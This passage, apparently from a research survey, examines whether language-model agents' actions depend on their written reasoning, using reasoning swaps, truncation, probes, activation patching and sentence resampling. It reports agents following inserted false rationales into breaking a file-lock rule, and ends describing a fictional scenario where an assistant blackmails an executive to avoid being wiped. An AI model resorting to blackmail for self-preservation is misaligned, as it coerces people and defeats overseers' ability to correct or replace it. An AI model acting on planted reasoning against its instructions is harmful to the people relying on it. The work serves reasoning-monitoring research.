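When the history said the file was locked, changing the reasoning raised the number of times Qwen3-8B moved the file from 0 to 43, a text effect of 38 percentage points. With the reasoning fixed, changing the history altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs, so the direct history effect was under 2 points. The agent followed its reasoning and broke the rule even though its prompt still contained the opening message saying that the file was locked.

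The history had some influence, but seldom enough to change the command, so counting commands alone would suggest that it had almost no effect. With the locked history, switching to the reasoning for the unlocked version raised the average log probability of the move by 15.7. Switching the history instead, and keeping the reasoning for the locked version, raised it by 7.5, about half as much.

In these pairs, copying one line from the opening message was enough to get the correct lock. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore made more pairs in which the background job had toggled the file once, so its current lock was the opposite of the value in that message.

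| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B (122 pairs): moves if locked now | Moves if unlocked now | Qwen3.5-9B (303 pairs): moves if locked now | Moves if unlocked now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Own reasoning | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Reasoning for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models moved the file more often when it was locked, because they acted on the outdated opening value. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file less often when it was locked, and swapping the reasoning reversed this pattern again. So its action depended on the reasoning even when the model had to infer something that no message stated.

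With Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, swapping the reasoning changed little. The model's own reasoning still affected its actions, cutting unsafe moves from 98 to 7 compared with no reasoning, though it did not increase correct moves. A swap measures only the difference between two texts, and here both led the agent to leave the file alone in nearly every pair. The model's reasoning probably did not establish the new lock reliably enough for the model to recommend a move in only one version.

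### Editing only the stated facts

A swap replaces everything in the reasoning, including the facts, the inferences and the planned command. To test whether the facts mattered on their own, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock in the model's own reasoning, for example changing "beta.log is locked" to "beta.log is unlocked". As a control, they put the same lock words in capital letters, which kept the meaning.

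The reversed statements changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. For Qwen3-8B, 107 traces for the locked version had a statement the researchers could edit, and none of the edited traces led the agent to move the file. The edits did raise the log probability of the move, 28% as much as a full swap did for Qwen3-8B and 23% as much for Qwen3.5-9B.

In one edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B, for example, alpha.log was listed as unlocked, but the trace still contained an instruction not to touch it and the conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent locked report.txt, so it seems to have acted on the conclusion and disregarded the altered fact that contradicted it.

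The facts may still have played a role despite this result. The researchers made the edit after the model had written its plan, so any influence the facts had on the plan came before the edit. The edit also missed statements that covered several files at once or used a pronoun, so some traces still contained the original fact.

### Asking about the state and reading it from activations

When an agent writes no reasoning, someone who wants to know why it acted as it did might ask it what the current state is. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the agent whether a given file was currently locked and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

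| Last written value | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Own reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still current | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated by a toggle | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.28 is worse than guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the last written value even after a toggle had made it wrong. Reasoning corrected many of these answers. It did not reduce the deficit for Qwen3.5-9B, which fits that model's failure to make more correct moves after a toggle.

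A correct answer does not guarantee a safe action either. Qwen3-8B's answers were nearly perfect for files whose written value was current, but when it acted without reasoning, most of its violations involved those same files.

Researchers can also try to read the state from the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the lock from these numbers. The probes for Qwen3-8B reached an average accuracy of 79% on new episodes, but a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt reached 77%, so the activations offered no clear advantage. A short program that replayed the events was always right. The probes' AUROC also fell from about 0.9 on current values to between 0.54 and 0.61 on outdated ones.

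Even an accurate probe shows only that a fact is decodable, and testing whether the model uses it takes an intervention. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one version of a prompt, replaces some of its activations with those from the other version, and measures how far the output moves. For an output x, such as the log probability of moving the file, the recovered fraction is

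R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked).

R is 0 if the replaced activations made no difference and 1 if they accounted for the whole difference between the versions.

In the later layers of Qwen3-8B, the most accurate probe could separate locked from unlocked files almost perfectly just before the model answered. Replacing only the component of the activations that this probe reads had almost no effect on the answer, with an R of at most 0.02. The researchers found a different direction by averaging the differences between pairs of prompts. It predicted the lock slightly less well, but replacing the component along it recovered about as much as replacing all the activations at that position.

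Patching also showed that the answer and the action draw on different parts of the input. The researchers gave the model the same history and then either asked about the lock or prompted it for a command, with no reasoning in between. In the middle layers, the part of the history after the lock statement carried up to 0.57 of the effect on the action in Qwen3-8B and up to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B. It carried at most 0.19 of the effect on the answer in Qwen3-8B and 0.06 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question in both models. An agent's answer about the state may therefore come from a different process than its action.

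### Training a model to reject a wrong rationale

The file-lock agents followed reasoning that contradicted their own history, but training can make a model less likely to do this. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose between two possible actions in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. One action came from an expert's record of the task, and the untrained model had proposed the other for the same situation. The model reasoned freely and earned its main reward for picking the expert's action, regardless of its reasoning.

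The researchers then tested the original and the trained model on 400 new pairs. They let each model reason normally, had it choose without reasoning, or inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the other action as if the model had already written it. In the last case, the model could add only its final choice.

| | Original model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
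| Correct without reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct after the wrong rationale | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Follows the wrong rationale | 81.75 | 28.25 |

After training, the model followed the wrong rationale about a third as often as before. Some of this improvement reflects better judgment of the actions rather than a weaker effect of the text. When the model reasoned for itself, it missed the expert's action in 55% of pairs before training and 13.5% after. The alternative actions in the training data were the original model's own proposals. If the test pairs were built the same way, the wrong rationale often argued for an action the original model already favored.

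These error rates set a lower limit on the rationale's effect. Even if the model chose the alternative in every one of those errors, the wrong rationale made that choice more common by about 27 points before training and 15 points after it. The wrong rationale reduced the original model's accuracy by 43 points, nearly all it had, and the trained model's by 36, so the text still had considerable influence after training.

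The original model did slightly better when its reasoning was removed, while the trained model lost 5.75 points, or 23 of the 400 pairs. By this measure, unlike the previous one, training made the choices depend more on the reasoning. The two results are compatible if the trained model makes better use of its own reasoning and is also better at rejecting an argument for a bad action.

### Resistance lowers measured dependence

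An agent that rejects bad reasoning is safer to use, because a mistaken inference or a sentence an attacker inserted is less likely to lead to a harmful command. But when a researcher corrupts the reasoning and the action stays the same, the standard tests record low dependence, which readers often take as a sign of post-hoc rationalization.

Suppose two bug-fixing agents both see an error at line 412, and a researcher changes their written reasoning to place the bug at line 380. The first agent never uses its reasoning. The second compares the reasoning with the error message, notices the mismatch, and trusts the message. Both edit line 412, even though the written reasoning can influence only the second agent.

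In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing agents' reasoning by intervention, researchers inserted a premise denying that humans cause climate change into an agent's reasoning. The final answer hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.97 to the original, and they concluded that the reasoning was a post-hoc justification. The agent may instead have rejected the premise because it contradicted what the agent had learned in training. The researchers also found that on general-knowledge questions, longer reasoning was associated with answers closer to the original. They suggest that a longer trace gives the model more chances to return to its original view. If the model writes out that correction, part of the written reasoning does affect the answer.

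Edits consistent with the history would better distinguish the two bug-fixing agents. For example, the altered reasoning might propose writing a test before the repair, when either order is sensible. Only an agent that uses its reasoning would then tend to change its order. Researchers could also ask the model to find the altered step, as *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) does. But a model that finds a change when asked may still overlook it when acting, just as the file-lock agents could answer correctly about a lock and then move the file.

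The file-lock swap is strong evidence that actions depend on the written reasoning, because the agents followed the inserted reasoning even though the history contradicted it. It also shows that the agents had little protection against wrong reasoning. But they had to give a command as soon as the inserted reasoning ended, so they could not correct it in writing.

### Recovery when the model can keep reasoning

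von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models that opportunity. They tested nine openly available reasoning models, which developers have trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The problems came from mathematics, science and logic, and the researchers kept only those that every model had solved: 600, 231 and 326, respectively.

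The researchers cut each model's own correct reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven edits. Two edits were meant to be harmless and added either a correct next step written by another model or a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The original model then continued from the edited reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five answers were correct.

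Most models recovered from nearly every edit. Larger models did better, and early edits did more damage than late ones. In one test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B was correct 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, dropped from 63% to 46%.

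The models often recovered by expressing doubt about what they had just written. When the start of a passage on bias in machine learning was inserted into one model's reasoning, the model briefly continued on that topic, remarked that it had gone off track, and returned to its problem about a two-digit number. A classifier found such doubt in 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

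To test whether doubt helps cause recovery, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" right after the edits on the logic problems. After an unrelated passage at the 10% point, this raised the share of recovered problems by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step it added less than one point, perhaps because most models already recovered from those. Recovery also took extra text. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the reasoning grew by an average of 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

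The edit changed what these models wrote next, and they reached the right answer through that new text. Comparing only their final answers would make the models look independent of the edited step. An answer can therefore depend little on one sentence but heavily on the reasoning as a whole. The tests also made recovery easier, because every model had already solved every problem and the correct steps before the edit usually remained in place. Recovery is harder for an agent that acts before it notices the mistake, since some commands can't be undone.

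### Paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems more consistently than any other edit, including the deliberate mistakes. It also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models in the length comparison, three of them by about 60%. The other two models wrote several times as much as before.

von Recum and colleagues trace the loss to style. The paraphrases removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same assertive manner. Doubt appeared in less than 8% of the sentences they wrote afterwards, about half the normal share. They checked their work less and stopped earlier. Adding "Wait" after a paraphrase at the 10% point raised recovery on the logic problems by 3 points, which gives this account some support.

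Changes in meaning could explain part of the loss. A language model compared 100 paraphrases per subject with the originals and classified 93% as equivalent in mathematics, 98% in science and 92% in logic. The paraphrase also replaced all the reasoning up to the cut, whereas the other edits affected a single step. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) controls for length by keeping the paraphrase at about the same number of words, and compares log probabilities before and after paraphrasing.

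Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy in the 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, but the traces were short and gave the model little opportunity to correct itself. In a long trace, wording can affect the answer without carrying a hidden message, by making the model more or less likely to check its work.

This may not extend to agents, because the models in these experiments only answered questions. The closest comparison is the file-lock task, where putting the reasoning in capital letters changed a complete command in only one case. The comparison is imperfect because capitals preserve the hedges and self-corrections that a paraphrase tends to remove, and because the agent had to act immediately instead of continuing to write in capitals.

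## Cutting the reasoning short

The models that recovered from a wrong step needed a lot of additional text to do so. Agents can write thousands of tokens before a single action, but their choice of action may stop changing before they finish writing. To find where it stops changing, researchers cut the reasoning at many places and force the model to act at each one.

### Finding the commitment point

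The researcher repeats the truncation test on one recorded decision, keeping a little more of the reasoning each time until the whole trace is included. At each cut, the researcher adds a fixed ending that makes the model name its action immediately, then checks which available action the model gives the highest probability.

Write π_k(a) for the probability of action a at cut k, and â_k for the action with the highest probability there. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the preferred action no longer changes:

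k* = min { k : â_j = â_k for all j ≥ k }.

Suppose an agent in a maze chooses to move up, and when its reasoning is cut short at eight successive points, its preferred moves are right, right, up, right, up, up, up, up. The agent commits at the fifth cut, because its preference stays the same from there on. It also prefers up at the third cut, but switches back to right at the fourth. Lanham and colleagues made similar cuts in 2023, but they measured how often the answer changed, not when it settled.

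Every trace has a commitment point under this definition, even if only at the last cut, so only its position is informative. Nobody can identify that point while the agent is still reasoning, because it depends on all the later cuts. The definition also counts a tiny lead for one action as a preference. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this by requiring the top answer to lead by a set margin.

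### A grid world with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues applied this test to gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model, in their grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 text map. At each step the model is given the current map and whether it holds the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasons, then moves left, right, up or down.

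The researchers tracked 1,276 decisions from 95 runs. The median trace before a single move had 1,480 tokens and the longest had 9,733. They cut each trace at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart, which gave 98,310 forced choices.

The probability of the move the agent eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 over the final quarter. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. Commitment came earlier in short traces, at 32% of the way through in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest.

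The model's preferred move settled gradually. It changed six times on average before the commitment point, and the chance of a change at the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model preferred a different move at some later cut in 8.9% of cases. The method may have caused some of these changes, because cuts often fall in the middle of a sentence, and a model that has just begun to discuss moving up may answer "up" when forced to choose.

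The decision appeared in the text much later than in the forced choices. The researchers dated the announcement to the first concluding sentence that named the eventual move, provided that no later sentence named a different one. In total, 753 decisions had such a sentence, and in all but one of these the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. This standard is strict because a single later mention of another move postpones the announcement. Readers would often have had earlier clues, since only 37% of decisions settled before the trace first mentioned any move as a candidate.

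Some early commitment reflects the model's habit of moving right. With no reasoning, it gave an average probability of 0.66 to moving right in the decisions where it eventually did so, but only 0.14 to moving up or down in the decisions that ended that way. Decisions to move right also settled earliest. As with the small models that favored one answer letter, a stable choice may be a default that didn't depend on the reasoning.

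### An idle second half

If the preferred move never changes after the midpoint, the agent would have made the same move without the second half of its reasoning. The first half may still have produced the decision. In the grid world it probably did in many cases, since the move the agent eventually made started with an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess among four moves. An unnecessary second half therefore does not show that the whole trace is a post-hoc rationalization.

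A reader cannot easily tell the reasoning before the commitment point from the reasoning after it. Okcu and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in 1,004 of the decisions. The share of sentences describing the map fell from 68% before the commitment point to 29% after it, while the share working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. The sentences that look most like problem-solving thus became more common once the preference had settled. When people checked a sample, they found that 78% of the sentences labeled as solving were labeled correctly.

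*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents can do whole tasks without the later part of their reasoning. The tasks came from WebShop, where the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out science tasks through text commands. Oh and Lee cut recorded reasoning traces every 16 tokens, forced an action at each cut, and noted whether it matched the action after full reasoning. They used these records to train a small program to decide when to stop the reasoning, then ran agents with it.

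| Environment and model | Success, full reasoning (%) | Success, no reasoning (%) | Success, stopped early (%) | Reasoning tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 13.2 | 42.8 | 42 |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5 | 18.3 | 36.3 | 39 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1 | 32.0 | 49.2 | 52 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 18 |

The first agent lost more than two thirds of its successes when all its reasoning was removed, but almost none when about two fifths was removed. Stopping the reasoning at a fixed length worked less well, giving 39.0% success instead of 42.8% with nearly the same number of tokens per task. This suggests that the useful part of the reasoning ends at different places in different decisions.

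A forced choice shows what the model would do if it had to stop, which may differ from where it would end up if it continued. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measures where it would end up on logic puzzles by cutting the reasoning at each tenth of its length and sampling 16 continuations. For gpt-oss-20b, the median share of continuations that reached the original answer first hit 90% at four fifths of the trace. This result isn't directly comparable with the 0.49 from the grid world, because the tasks and thresholds differ, but it is a reason not to treat a stable forced choice as a final decision. In arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes models that could often answer directly from the prompt, did worse when their reasoning was cut partway through, and settled on an answer only near the end.

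### Knowing the map and choosing a move

Okcu and colleagues tested whether an agent changes its preferred move because it has corrected a mistake about the map. They interrupted 46 decisions after each sentence of reasoning and asked the model six questions, about walls on its four sides, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer switching between right and wrong. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct.

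The paper's title refers to a measure of how well a move fits what the model appears to know. The researchers trained probes to estimate, from the model's activations, a probability distribution q over the possible states of the game. They also gave each state s a value g(s), fitted so that the agent's own moves tended to lead to states with higher values. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent makes move a in state s, the belief-action gap is

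R = max over a′ of E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))],

where E_q is the average over the estimated states. In an example they constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. An agent that knew its exact state before choosing could expect 5.34. The further difference of 1.39 is the cost of uncertainty and does not count towards the gap.

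Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it. The loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the moves closer to the estimated beliefs without sharpening those beliefs. But the measure is rough, since the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, and random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The probes also read the end of the prompt in one condition and the end of a long trace in the other, so they may have located the agent less precisely because the map was further away.

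### Borrowed reasoning and one added sentence

In the 396 mismatched pairs described earlier, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning that had led to a different move. They cut the reasoning at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its length. At every cut, the model gave the move that belonged to the reasoning an average probability between 0.598 and 0.673, compared with 0.129 to 0.165 for the move that belonged to the prompt. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

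The effect at the 10% cut is surprisingly large, because with their own prompts the agents had given their eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace. The borrowed passages may have come from traces in which the agent settled on a move unusually early.

In another test, Okcu and colleagues left the reasoning before the cut unchanged and added one sentence. It claimed that a second look at the grid showed that the correct move was the runner-up, the one with the second-highest probability. The results below cover the 201 cuts where the runner-up was not the move the agent eventually made.

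| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the recommended move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

The neutral sentence described earlier changed the model's preferred move much less often than the recommendation did, so the recommendation itself accounts for most of the effect. The recommendation had less effect when the model was more confident, but even when the model was almost certain, that one sentence changed its move more than half the time.

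This limits what "commitment" can mean. High confidence mostly comes late in the trace, when the preference has usually settled, yet what the model read there could still change its choice. The later text did not change the choice, but a different second half could have. The test probably overstates how easily this would happen in practice, because the sentence named the move and the model had to act on it at once. The models that von Recum and colleagues studied often rejected inserted errors when they could keep writing.

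### Decodable does not mean used

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by editing the model's activations without changing the text. They edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced choice, because a trained readout could predict the model's decisiveness (how strongly its probabilities concentrate on one move) from the activations there. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions from the length of the reasoning.

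Most of the edits failed. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the entire activations over the 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

A readout is trained only to predict accurately, so it can rely on information that the model's later computation doesn't use. For example, trace length predicts decisiveness fairly well because agents are usually more decided late in a trace, but the number of tokens is unlikely to determine the move. Similarly, in the file-lock task, the direction that best revealed a lock had almost no effect on the model's answer.

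The failed edits do not prove that the model ignores these activations. The readout predicted how decided the model was, whereas the edits were supposed to change which move it chose. The model could also still use the map and all the earlier reasoning, which the edits left intact. Okcu and colleagues had no edit known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their procedure could succeed at all. They limit the result to the layers, directions and types of edit they tried. Activation edits do control actions in other settings. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that such edits switched a model's call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of new tool pairs across eight models.

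### Choices readable before the reasoning starts

In the grid world, the choice mostly formed during the reasoning, but for some questions researchers can predict a model's answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. A probe predicted the final answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behavior and sports, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably formed those answers as they wrote.

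The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than a push of equal size in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model gave the correct answer about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi. After the edit, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the opposite answer. The edit also covered the answer tokens, so some flips may have come from directly favoring the word "yes" or "no". When Cox and colleagues tried the method on one reasoning model, it rarely changed the answer.

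Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models rarely needed their reasoning on the anachronism questions, but they still followed it when it contained a deliberate mistake, which changed more than half of every model's answers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, come closer to agents by studying a single action, whether to call a tool. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests. Its early prediction agreed with its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The probe may partly detect whether a suitable tool is available, which is clear from the prompt and largely determines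 what the model should do.

At the strongest settings, adding or subtracting the tool-call direction reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. Asked to play a song when the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not. After the edit, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The researchers applied the edit throughout the reasoning and the response, so it could have changed decisions by changing the written reasoning, by bypassing it, or both.

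Models do not always decide on an action early. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe on its activations at the prompt predicted the decision almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When it reasoned, the activations predicted the decision only about as well as the text alone for most of the trace, and then the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end.

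### Answers that settle partway through

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard multiple-choice questions on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It used three methods to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe on the activations, forcing the model to answer early, and a second language model that read the trace so far and reported whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the second model matched them only later in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

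They compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones. On one history question, the probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, but the model still went through all four options three times. Such rechecking is sometimes genuine, though. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces, but 2.0% in traces where the probe stayed confident throughout.

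A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may instead detect the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this in a synthetic reasoning task at positions just before the model named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. This objection is weaker for the results on recall questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a probe that used the whole trace so far predicted the final answer better than the next answer mentioned. Boppana and colleagues also got similar results from forced answers, which need no probe.

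In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three models problems in mathematics, logic and science, and cut off the models' reasoning after each sentence. They placed the commitment boundary at the sentence that most raised the model's confidence in the answer it was forced to give at that point. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary fell after 43% to 68% of the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems, but after only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

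This sudden jump contrasts with the grid world, where the same model, gpt-oss-20b, settled gradually. Problem selection may explain part of the difference, because Scalena and colleagues left out every problem the model could solve without reasoning and every trace that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. A mathematical answer may also depend on one calculation, while an agent choosing a move compares several acceptable options. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they caution that agents may have no commitment boundary or one that looks quite different.

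They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier part intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The setup favors a higher figure for the later text, because the correct derivation was still in the model's context when it answered. Even so, altering half the numbers in the supposedly idle part changed more than a quarter of the answers. As with the sentence added in the grid world, the later text could affect the answer even though the model did not need it.

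## Resampling sentences to test stated motives

Cutting off a trace tests the combined effect of everything after the cut. A developer may instead want to test a single sentence, especially one that gives a reason. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes "The change should stay as small as possible" and then edits one line instead of rewriting the function. A researcher could test whether that sentence led to the small edit by deleting the sentence and letting the agent continue.

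Deleting a stated motive once is a weak test, because the agent may write the same idea again three sentences later. The bug report and the earlier reasoning that prompted the idea are still in the input. The agent's code edit then stays the same even if the idea caused it. If the researcher fills the gap with other words, the agent may disregard them because they don't fit, as many reasoning models did with inserted errors. Resampling addresses both problems, because the model writes the replacements itself and the researcher can check whether the idea returns.

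### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, proposed a measure of this kind for sentences in a reasoning trace. To test sentence S_i, they keep the trace up to the sentence before it and generate 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence T_i and ends in an answer A′. They also generate 100 continuations that keep S_i and end in an answer A. Sometimes the model simply writes S_i again in other words, so they leave those cases out:

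importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ].

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". To judge this, a second model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs in the data. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln[ p(a) / q(a) ].

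This measure is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It does not show whether the sentence made a particular answer more or less likely.

The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal the sentence's effect, because the model has not yet done the calculation.

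The two methods also rank sentences differently. Calculations have the largest effect when the model is forced to answer, while plans and expressions of doubt matter more under resampling. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but resampling it has less effect because once the model has decided to do the calculation, most continuations will contain it anyway.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The traces in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences on average, and testing every sentence in a trace of that length requires about 14,400 continuations.

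### When the idea comes back

Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence that replaces S_i, so the idea can still return later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore follow it through the rest of the trace. They resample from the position of the original sentence and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears or they reach a set limit. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds in which the idea came back:

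resilience(S_i) = min { k : max_j sim(S_i, T_j^(k)) ≤ τ },

where T_j^(k) are the new sentences after k returns, sim is the similarity in meaning, and τ is the median similarity.

They then calculate a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, from the continuations in which the idea stays absent:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Suppose a researcher resamples the bug-fixing agent's sentence about keeping the change small, producing 100 continuations (the numbers here are invented). In 40 of them, the replacement sentence has the same meaning as the original, so the researcher drops those continuations. The other 60 divide as follows.

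| Continuations | Number | One-line edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 |
| Sentence replaced, idea returns later | 40 | 32 |
| Sentence replaced, idea stays absent | 20 | 8 |

Counterfactual importance uses all 60, of which 40 (67%) end in a one-line edit:

0.67 ln(0.67 / 0.80) + 0.33 ln(0.33 / 0.20) ≈ 0.05.

The stricter measure uses only the last row, where the share is 40%:

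0.40 ln(0.40 / 0.80) + 0.60 ln(0.60 / 0.20) ≈ 0.38.

The ordinary measure is much lower because the idea came back in two thirds of the traces it used.

The stricter measure can also exaggerate an effect. An agent that decides to rewrite the function for some other reason is unlikely to write that the change should be small. In some of the 20 traces, the decision may therefore have caused the idea's absence, rather than the reverse. Repeated resampling reduces this problem because it replaces a sentence when the idea returns instead of discarding the whole trace, but the final comparison still includes only traces from which the idea disappeared.

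Both measures leave everything before position i in place. If the agent wrote at the start of its trace that the change should be small, that statement stays in the input and can still influence the edit.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Macar and colleagues used these measures to study models that write about their own survival before they blackmail someone. In the scenario, an AI assistant called Alex goes through the email of a fictional consulting firm at 4:53 p.m. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it, and that only the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, can stop this. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. Alex can send emails, and in some runs it threatens to expose him.

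The researchers tested four openly available reasoning models: two Qwen models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and a Llama-based Nemotron model. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival"), identifying leverage over Johnson, or generating a plan.

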